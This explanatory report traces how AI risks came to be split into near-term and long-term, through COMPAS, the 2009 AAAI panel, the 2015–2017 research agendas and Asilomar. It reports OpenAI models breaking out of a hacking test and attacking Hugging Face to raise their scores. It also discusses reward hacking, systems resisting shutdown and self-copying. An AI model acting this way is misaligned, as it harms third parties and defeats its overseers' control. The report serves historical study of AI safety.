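# Near-term and long-term AI risk: the history of a distinction

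## What do people mean by near-term and long-term AI risk?

For more than a decade, people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence have divided them into near-term and long-term risks. A near-term risk is a harm that AI already causes or that people expect it to cause soon. A long-term risk is a harm they expect from AI much more capable than the systems of their day, or one whose effects would last a very long time. The labels "present harms" and "speculative risks" draw a different distinction, though many writers use the two pairs interchangeably.

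### A sentencing score and an escaped model

COMPAS is a software tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. For *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation, ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

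The scores affected sentencing. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, looked at the high score of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Babler threw out a plea deal in which the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. After the creator of COMPAS testified at an appeal hearing that he had not designed it for sentencing, Babler cut the term to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have given without the score.

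Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis, and Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues thought the charge of bias was far from clear in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016). ProPublica's own figures suggest why people could disagree. The software made mistakes at roughly the same overall rate for both groups, but the kind of mistake differed, so whether it was biased depends on which comparison is used to judge fairness.

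Writers on AI risk seem to have agreed that the COMPAS case was a near-term issue. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, treated it as one, and so did the essay on the University of Cambridge's page *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, observed that near-term issues tend to be concrete, fairly well understood and tied to recent applications of AI. COMPAS fit that description because courts were already using it and reporters with access to records could count its errors.

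In the other, more recent case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had broken out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models were looking for material that would help them score higher on the test. The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the incident the first real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario. Others dispute that description. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

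Until then, the risk of AI escaping human control had usually been classed as long-term. Baum's example of a worry about the distant future is an AI that takes over the world. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), put privacy and algorithmic bias on the short-term side and "less certain" concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities, on the long-term side. Loss of control was classed as long-term because the systems of the day were judged incapable of it. As late as February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on that assessment.

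### The terms behind the labels

Narrow AI does one kind of task in one domain, such as scoring defendants or reading medical scans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all the mental tasks people can do, and superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all of them. Baum traces the split between narrow and general AI to the failure of early predictions of human-level machines, after which most researchers turned to narrow systems that worked. A minority kept working on general intelligence, which many of them considered a different kind of thing that needed different research. "Near-term" therefore came to suggest narrow AI and "long-term" to suggest AGI, although neither term describes how broad a system's abilities are. A large language model does not fit neatly into either category, since it can write code, draft letters and answer medical questions.

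An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The term refers to how bad the outcome would be, not when it would happen.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them. Published definitions differ in scope. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and focus on systems that actively undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people passively hand over control with "no clear path" to getting it back. The July incident probably falls short of both definitions, since OpenAI noticed and intervened. The observers in Booth's article were using the phrase more loosely.

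A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Timelines differ enough that the same risk can be long-term on one and near-term on another. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, placed the dangers of misaligned superintelligence at least five to ten years away. The scenario *AI 2027*, which El Louadi criticizes, treated superhuman AI as likely by 2027, then two years away.

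AI ethics researchers study whether the systems in use are fair, whether anyone is held accountable for the harm those systems do, and whether the people affected can find out how decisions were made. AI safety researchers study how to keep increasingly capable systems reliable and under human oversight, and many worry about existential risk. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarise the difference by saying that ethics researchers treat the alignment of AI with human values as a problem of justice, while safety researchers treat it as a problem of control.

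### Sorting topics, sorting people and setting priorities

The modest use of the labels is to divide up a research agenda. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, lists examples of worthwhile short-term and long-term research, and a reader could take up topics from both lists without contradiction. The paper was the basis of an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. This use of the labels is uncontroversial. Even Prunkl and Whittlestone, who criticize the distinction, grant that researchers need some way of dividing so broad a field to state their problems clearly, collaborate and notice gaps.

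Writers have also used the same words to name two groups of people. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote of "two seemingly separate communities", and Baum called them "presentists" and "futurists". These names are approximate. Baum conceded that some experts belong to both groups, and *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on AI policy, describes the communities as "fuzzy" and their members' beliefs as overlapping.

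Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the researchers are, although they compared ethics and safety rather than near-term and long-term risk. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, mapped who had written with whom, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. That is a strong pattern, but the camps are partly a product of the method, which assigned authors by counting keywords in their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both lists, so many researchers touch on both subjects even if they mostly collaborate within one camp.

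The distinction causes trouble when people use it to rank priorities. Baum already defines the two sides by what they would prioritize. Futurists claim that "attention should go to" the potential for radically transformative AI, and presentists claim that it should go to existing and near-term AI.

The argument for the futurist ranking, as Baum reconstructs it, starts from the premise that all lives count equally. Future lives then count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive today. Even a small chance of an event that would end or redirect civilisation would therefore outweigh almost anything happening now. Baum noticed the irony that the same principle of equality makes racial bias in sentencing objectionable. Someone who accepts the principle may prioritise the defendant in Broward County or risks to civilisation, depending on whether they count future people.

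Presentists argue that researchers can study existing systems and test whether repairs work, whereas much about hypothetical future systems is guesswork. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends dealing with more urgent harms first, especially as researchers face limited resources. A writer in the magazine Undark accepted that society could in theory address both immediate and long-term concerns, but thought that in practice "money and attention are finite". This reasoning leads easily to the distraction argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines as the claim that a focus on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from real, immediate harms.

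Calling an issue near-term or long-term does not settle how important it is or how soon work on it should start. Someone who calls a biased sentencing score a near-term issue may still think it matters for generations, because it may entrench an inequality that is hard to undo. Loss of control can be considered a long-term issue that needs work now, because the work will take decades. Much of the dispute over the labels arises because people treat an issue's label as a reason to fund it or leave it alone.

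### Why "speculative" does not mean "long-term"

Magazines and newspapers often contrast real harms with imagined ones. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a typical example, calls wrongful arrests and discrimination in criminal justice "existing dangers" and the power to wipe out humanity "imagined". This resembles the distinction between near-term and long-term, but calling a harm "present" or "speculative" is also a claim about how good the evidence for it is. "Near" and "long" refer only to when a harm will come, or how advanced the AI behind it will be.

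A risk can be long-term or speculative without being both. Global warming, which Baum uses as a comparison, does most of its harm in the future, but the evidence for it is strong. Malicious disinformation is a near-term risk that has been called speculative. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They set three "speculative" harms against three "real" ones, and listed malicious disinformation first among the speculative harms. Language models good enough to produce it were already freely available, but Kapoor and Narayanan called the harm speculative because they had seen no prominent campaigns that used them.

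They contrasted it with the misinformation that comes from careless use of the same tools. Their example was the news site CNET, which had drafted 77 financial advice articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. Both harms belonged to 2023, but only the second was documented as having happened.

Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan did not limit their "real" column to harms that had already happened. It included the danger that hackers would take over AI personal assistants and use them to leak data or shut down systems, which was largely a prediction when they wrote. They argued that it belonged there because existing models were already vulnerable. "Real" here seems to mean that the harm could happen without a leap in capability, which is close to what "near-term" means.

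El Louadi, who shares their suspicion of talk about extinction, separated evidence from closeness in time more clearly, giving each its own column in a table of AI risks. The table lists bias as measured and immediate, and misaligned superintelligence as hypothetical and years away, so the risk with more evidence is also the closer one. For AI that repeatedly improves itself, it lists the evidence as "unobserved" and the time as "unknown". A writer who had only the words near-term and long-term would have to guess a date to classify that risk.

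The choice of words affects what an audience is likely to conclude. Calling a risk long-term invites the reply that there is time to prepare, while calling it speculative invites the reply that we should wait for evidence. An event can change the second reply much faster than the passage of time can. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described loss of control as a set of "hypothesised scenarios". By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern", and pointed to experiments on whether models resist shutdown or copy themselves. The main change in those six months was in the evidence.

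The history of the labels depends on how people came to conflate these meanings. This report traces who first divided AI's dangers by time and why, and how a way of arranging research topics became an accusation that one group was distracting the public from another's concerns. Critics found that the two words combined several distinct scales, so the report also examines whether their proposed replacements, such as "medium-term" and "transformative AI", did any better. It then covers what "long-term" can mean once forecasts put advanced AI only a few years away, and whether talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms. Governments have adopted other vocabularies since 2023, and some researchers now classify risks by cause. Finally, the report examines whether either change has settled the old argument about priorities or only restated it in new terms.

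## Who first divided AI's dangers by time?

The statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine within the twentieth century, according to a page of his quotations on the website organism.earth. In 1965 he described such a machine as one that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided, in a line that Baum quotes, that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

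In 1970 Good also argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces the argument in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good wanted an association to study the matter and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He also doubted that operators could simply switch the machine off, since it could recommend who got the operators' jobs and later replace them with robots.

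Other computer scientists disagreed about both the date and the danger. AI Impacts (2015), a group that collects forecasts of AI, describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American researchers. They were split roughly evenly over whether machines would match human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, or later. Asked separately about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible.

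The early forecasts were wrong. When John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, he hoped to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal that the roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, called "then-plausible". Researchers later retreated to narrow problems, and Baum traces the presentist outlook to that retreat. He also cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that colleagues avoided the grander goal because they feared that pursuing it would "risk losing our respectability".

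In 2008, the main American association for AI set up a panel that made one of the first prominent attempts to sort the dangers of AI by time.

### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term influence on society and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's 25 members included the leading AI researchers Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. After months of emails and phone calls, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

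Horvitz was responding to excitement and alarm outside the field. Ray Kurzweil and others were predicting a "singularity", a moment when machines smarter than people would bring extremely rapid change. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement". AAAI asked the panel, among other things, to review concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to address the myths and potential realities behind them.

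In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report published that August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described overall scepticism among the panel's members about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and wanted "a re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges".

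An early call to turn attention away from extreme outcomes came from leaders in AI research. They directed it at the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists, who they thought dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the good or harm ordinary applications could do. They also wanted to educate people about AI's promise, so at this stage attention to the shorter term was partly a way of defending the field.

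The interim report mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not explain it. The closest it came to an argument was a comparison with genetic engineering. In 1975 biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material and had paused some of their experiments, so they needed to act urgently. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. This contrast is a reasonable ground for comfort only as long as AI progress stays slow.

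Not every member shared this comfort. David McAllester chaired the group that assessed the fears about control. Lance Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity*, on his computer science blog, that McAllester believed computers could outthink people within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually. McAllester expected that people would first become able to converse easily with computers, which they would first notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later, a computer would build a better version of itself and repeat the process. The interim report contains only hints of such views. It records that some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, and that members saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave.

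Horvitz and Selman's 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* came with a reply from Itamar Arel, who thought the panel's outlook reflected frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. Arel thought one might well come in the "not so distant future" and warned that dismissing such scenarios could be a historic mistake. The recent work he mentioned included "deep machine learning", which Selman soon credited with speeding up the field.

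### What counted as shorter-term

A second group drew up the shorter-term list. The group recommended using AI to protect people's privacy, improving how people and machines work together, and making machines better at explaining their reasoning. It also discussed how automated systems could hand control back to people smoothly.

The same list included malicious use. Horvitz and Selman imagined malware that would learn about individuals and organisations over a long period, from many channels of information, and then secretly carry out damaging attacks. They knew of no such attacks, but recommended research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

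The panel treated AI-driven malware as a shorter-term risk and did not think the lack of evidence was a reason to wait, even though the risk was speculative by the standard that some later critics applied to disinformation. It was much less worried about an intelligence explosion, for which there was also no evidence. This seems to be because AI-driven malware required only improvements to existing viruses and learning methods, whereas an intelligence explosion required a machine nobody knew how to build.

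The interim report omits some harms that now seem obvious to include, such as discrimination by algorithms and unemployment. The New York Times reported, however, that the researchers had discussed threats to jobs. Mitchell told the newspaper that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the mass collection of personal data.

A third group worked on ethics and law, and its topics were not tied to either the near or the long term. Its members asked who would be liable for serious mistakes made by autonomous systems, including systems that might one day choose medical treatments or military targets. They also considered how people would respond to machines that displayed feelings they did not have.

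### How the groups acquired their time labels

The panel did not originally divide its groups by short term and long term. The group that wrote the shorter-term list, under Milind Tambe, was assigned to study the "nature and timing" of potentially disruptive advances. The conference programme for a July 2009 briefing, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), still described it that way. A month later, the interim report called it the "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges". The New York Times article had appeared in between, under a headline about machines outsmarting people, and the coverage may have encouraged the chairs to stress the shorter term.

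Horvitz later sharpened the division. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI, with a new report every five years. In his framing memo (Horvitz 2014, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*), he traced the idea to the AAAI panel and described its groups again, this time as teams for the near term, for "more speculative long-term outcomes" and for law and ethics. The following year Grosz, who chaired the study's standing committee, presented the panel's history in slides (Grosz, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*) and put the time labels into the groups' names.

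| Source | Tambe's group | McAllester's group |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, page for the 2008–09 panel | Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines |
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Shorter-Term Challenges | Pace, Concerns, Control |
| Horvitz, 2014 | opportunities and concerns in the near term | more speculative long-term outcomes |
| Grosz, 2015 | Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term | Longer-term Pace, Concerns, Control |

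The panel was supposed to investigate when disruptive advances would come, but the groups' names in these later descriptions already contain the answer. Horvitz also paired "speculative" with "long-term", which would lead a reader to think that the distant risks were also the poorly supported ones.

Horvitz's memo setting out the new study's agenda lists 18 topics, including privacy, democracy, warfare, criminal uses of AI and loss of control, without dividing them by time. Under "safety and autonomy", he pointed out that methods for keeping autonomous systems within safe limits would also be relevant to fears of losing control of intelligent machines. The same research could therefore address both near-term and long-term risks.

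He was also more open to studying those fears than the panel had been. In 2009 the panel had wanted to explain to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz now asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research would help. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, since studies could either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or help to prevent them. His own main concern was that useful AI was reaching hospitals and roads too slowly, and that people were dying as a result. He expected such delays to remain a greater concern than the worries some people had voiced about AI.

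### From mortgages to superintelligence

Meanwhile, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both well known for their concern about superintelligence, were discussing a harm that the panel's interim report had left out. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Their paper *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) was a draft chapter for a Cambridge handbook, which came out in June 2014 (MIRI, *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, 2014).

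The chapter opens with a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications "in the near future". The bank has hidden applicants' race from the algorithm, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When ten apparently equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If people can inspect the algorithm, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of applicants who have lived in poor areas. If it is a complicated neural network, people may never find out why. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought this might already be happening when they drafted the chapter, five years before ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS.

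They then turned to artificial general intelligence, which they called a "qualitatively different class of problem". The engineers of a nuclear reactor can list what might go wrong, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and design for each event. A general AI would act in many situations that nobody had listed. Its designers would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, for example that an action must not harm people, and the system would have to work out those consequences itself. The chapter then discusses whether machines could have moral status and ends with AI more intelligent than humans.

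The chapter's topics run roughly in order of increasing ability, from narrow systems to superhuman ones. Time enters into this order mainly because narrow systems already existed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not ask readers to neglect either end of the range, but a handbook chapter has to survey its subject, so its even coverage does not show how they would have divided a research budget.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

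By 2013 AI researchers were more willing to discuss the long term in public. That August, Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, chaired a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at a conference in Beijing. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that several of them had wondered whether anyone would come on a Friday afternoon, but the hall was full. The speakers argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. Thrun, who had been a member of the AAAI panel, was extremely optimistic and perhaps mainly wanted people not to be afraid. Bryson would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted that label.

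In May 2014 Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article in The Independent with a headline asking whether people were taking AI seriously enough. For the near term, they discussed weapons that choose and kill their own targets. For the medium term, they expected AI to transform the economy, bringing "both great wealth and great dislocation". Further ahead, they saw no physical law preventing machines from becoming more capable than human brains, and they repeated Good's argument that such machines could keep improving their own design.

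They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The first question is largely one of politics and law, and the second is at least partly one of engineering.

The pairing is memorable but not very precise. If people managed to control a superintelligence, it would still matter a great deal who they were. Control can also fail with ordinary automation. Horvitz's memo from the same year cites China Airlines flight 006 as a troubling example of what can happen when control passes between automated systems and people.

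The Independent article also disagreed with the AAAI panel about how much attention the best and worst outcomes of AI were getting. Five years earlier, the panel had thought that people were paying them too much attention. The article compared humanity to people who receive a message from a superior alien civilisation saying that it will arrive in a few decades, and who reply that they will leave the lights on. It said that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on these outcomes.

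In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about that time, Selman, the panel's co-chair, described how the mood had changed. In 2009, he said, the general feeling was that AI needed careful study but not urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically. Selman gave no count, so this is one well-placed researcher's impression.

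Selman's main explanation was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had developed many reasoning and planning methods that assumed perceptual input would come from some other source, but for fifty years little had been available. Selman said that even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, had driven "blind". Neural networks now provided that input. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed far more computing power and data to work, and many researchers had given up on them. Large companies were also investing in the field on an unprecedented scale. Selman still listed common sense and the deeper meaning of language as important unknowns.

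More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but Selman found no consensus on what to do about it. Biologists in 1975 had been able to contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy too. He considered it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that would monitor a system while it ran.

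## How did research agendas of 2015 to 2018 divide the work?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, does not divide that research by time. Its signatories asked that AI systems do what people want, and referred readers to an attached document with examples of useful research. People with very different expectations of AI could therefore sign it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, as did Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount that Etzioni later argued against Bostrom's view that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence.

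The attachment divides the work by time frame. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted it with advice from Horvitz, Selman and many others.

### What stood under each heading

The published version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* has separate parts on short-term and long-term priorities. Four technical themes appear in both.

| Theme | Short-term priorities | Long-term priorities |
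|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | Forecasting which jobs AI will automate; disruption of other markets; policies to soften the effects; better economic measures | None |
| Law and ethics | Liability for autonomous vehicles; machine ethics; autonomous weapons; privacy; professional ethics; policy | None |
| Verification | Proving that a system meets formal requirements | Doing so for systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
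| Validity | Preventing harmful behaviour in a system that meets its requirements | Giving very general systems human concepts and values |
| Security | Keeping attackers out | Also containing a system that may itself do harm |
| Control | Passing control between people and machines | Building systems that do not resist shutdown or correction |

Some of the short-term topics concerned a fairly distant future. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted research on a basic income and on how people fare when they do not need to work, such as ancient aristocrats and many present-day citizens of Qatar. The year before, Russell and Tegmark had written in The Independent that AI would transform the economy in the medium term. Their agenda with Dewey had only two periods, so they put this topic in the short term.

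Neither part has a separate entry on algorithmic discrimination. Race comes up in a warning that automation may widen income gaps along lines of race, class and gender. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already described a racially biased mortgage algorithm in their 2011 draft, but bias was evidently not yet a standard item on lists of short-term problems.

The paper does not explain why economics, law and ethics have no long-term entries. Machines that outperform people at most mental tasks would presumably affect employment more than the industrial automation of 2015, and would raise harder questions about who may own or command them. The omission does fit the contrast in The Independent between who controls AI and whether anyone can control it, and it leaves long-term risk as mainly an engineering problem.

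### The same problems in stronger machines

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark summed up verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Even with a correct proof, the system can still do harm if the assumptions are false or someone wrote the wrong requirements. Their example of the second failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. The robot empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt repeatedly.

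"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists systems that rewrite themselves as a long-term verification problem. Ideally, such a system would prove that its next version was safe before switching to it. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious method, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly establish the reliability of another system like itself without becoming inconsistent. Nobody knew whether this problem could be solved.

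The long-term versions of security and control treat the AI system itself as a possible adversary. Security researchers defend AI systems against hackers in the short term, and in the long term they may also need to build secure containers for the AI. Short-term control includes designing a smooth handover between a self-driving car and its driver. The long-term worry is that almost any task gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no wish to survive for its own sake, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

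Even so, the authors presented the long-term work as largely a continuation of the short-term work. They described long-term verification as "reprising the themes of short-term research", and thought that better guarantees for machine learning would help in both the short and long term. On this view, a researcher proving properties of self-driving cars in 2015 was already working on part of the long-term problem.

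### Home insurance

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark defined the long term by the goal of building systems that learn with "humanlike breadth" and surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and they gave no date for it. Their case for starting early needed only a non-negligible probability that researchers would succeed "in the foreseeable future". They conceded that estimates varied widely, but argued that few experts would confidently call the probability negligible, given the record of such predictions. They cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

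"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) compared a modest investment in research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their homes to burn down. Roughly, a precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it prevents multiplied by the probability of that loss. A 1% chance of losing a $300,000 house would justify spending up to $3,000.

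The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because a policy pays out when the house burns, whereas research done decades before a machine exists may turn out to be useless. The argument therefore also has to assume that work done now would reduce the danger. The overlap between the two lists partly supports this assumption, since work on verification would be useful even if human-level AI never came. The historical examples are also selective, as many of AI's own failed predictions, such as John McCarthy's, were far too optimistic. Still, a field that has often been wrong about dates has little basis for ruling an outcome out, which is all the argument requires.

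If the possible loss is human extinction, the same multiplication of probability by loss could justify an enormous budget, and futurists have used it that way. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked for a "modest investment" and did not compare its value with the value of research on jobs or privacy.

### Safety without superintelligence

The following year, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had signed the 2015 letter. The agenda covered only accidents, which it defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer had intended something else. It classified accidents by where the design process went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

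The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Or the designer may know what is wanted but be unable to check every decision, such as whether each stray object is rubbish or somebody's phone, which the paper calls the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong. A robot experimenting with new ways to mop might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

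Amodei and colleagues also explained why the simple remedies fail. A designer could try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for every change in its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. That helps, but doing nothing is not always harmless, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

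The classification in *Concrete Problems* cut across the 2015 division between short-term and long-term problems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had used the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt as a short-term example, and had discussed highly capable agents that seize control of their own reward signals among the long-term problems. *Concrete Problems* would count both as reward hacking. A researcher could study reward hacking in a weak system and hope to learn something about a strong one.

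Amodei and colleagues did not deny the long-term danger, but they thought accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They expected their approach to help with risks "both short- and long-term". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called the five problems "long-term research questions", minor at the time but important for future systems. The paper itself describes them as "ready for experimentation today". The two descriptions are compatible, since Olah's concerns when the problems would matter most and the paper's concerns when people could work on them. But the same paper could have been classed as long-term on the first description and near-term on the second.

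Some of the problems became more serious. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the definitions with real-world cases and examined those cases for difficulties that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

Because Amodei and colleagues started from existing machine learning, their five problems left out how a self-modifying system could verify its successor, a puzzle with no close counterpart in the systems of 2016. Deliberate misuse fell outside their definition of an accident, and they listed it instead among related topics, along with privacy, security, transparency, policy and fairness, which now had its own entry. They wrote that research on these topics had "both urgency and great promise".

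### Longer-term issues at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought leaders from universities and industry to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier, to look for shared principles. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled a draft from existing reports, revised it after a survey and again after small-group discussions, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

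The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are divided into "Research Issues", "Ethics and Values" and "Longer-term Issues". The first two headings are subjects but the third is a time period, so it is unclear where a principle about the ethics of distant AI belongs. The principles on safety, human control and the alignment of highly autonomous systems with human values are all listed under "Ethics and Values", although in 2015 Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had discussed aligning powerful systems with human values as a long-term technical problem.

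The five longer-term principles concern extremely capable AI. They call for caution about assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and the development of superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Another is that efforts to reduce risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", should be proportional to their expected impact. This principle goes further than the insurance argument. Anyone who considers extinction both possible and incomparably bad could use it to argue for putting long-term risks first, though the principle itself does not rank them that way.

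The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, from a different FLI-funded project, divides the work differently. One part, entitled "Addressing Nearer-Term Ethical Challenges versus Longer-Term Approaches to AI Safety", assigns ethics to the near term and safety to the long term, although the Asilomar participants had counted safety as an ethical matter and Amodei and colleagues had tied it to the machine learning of the time.

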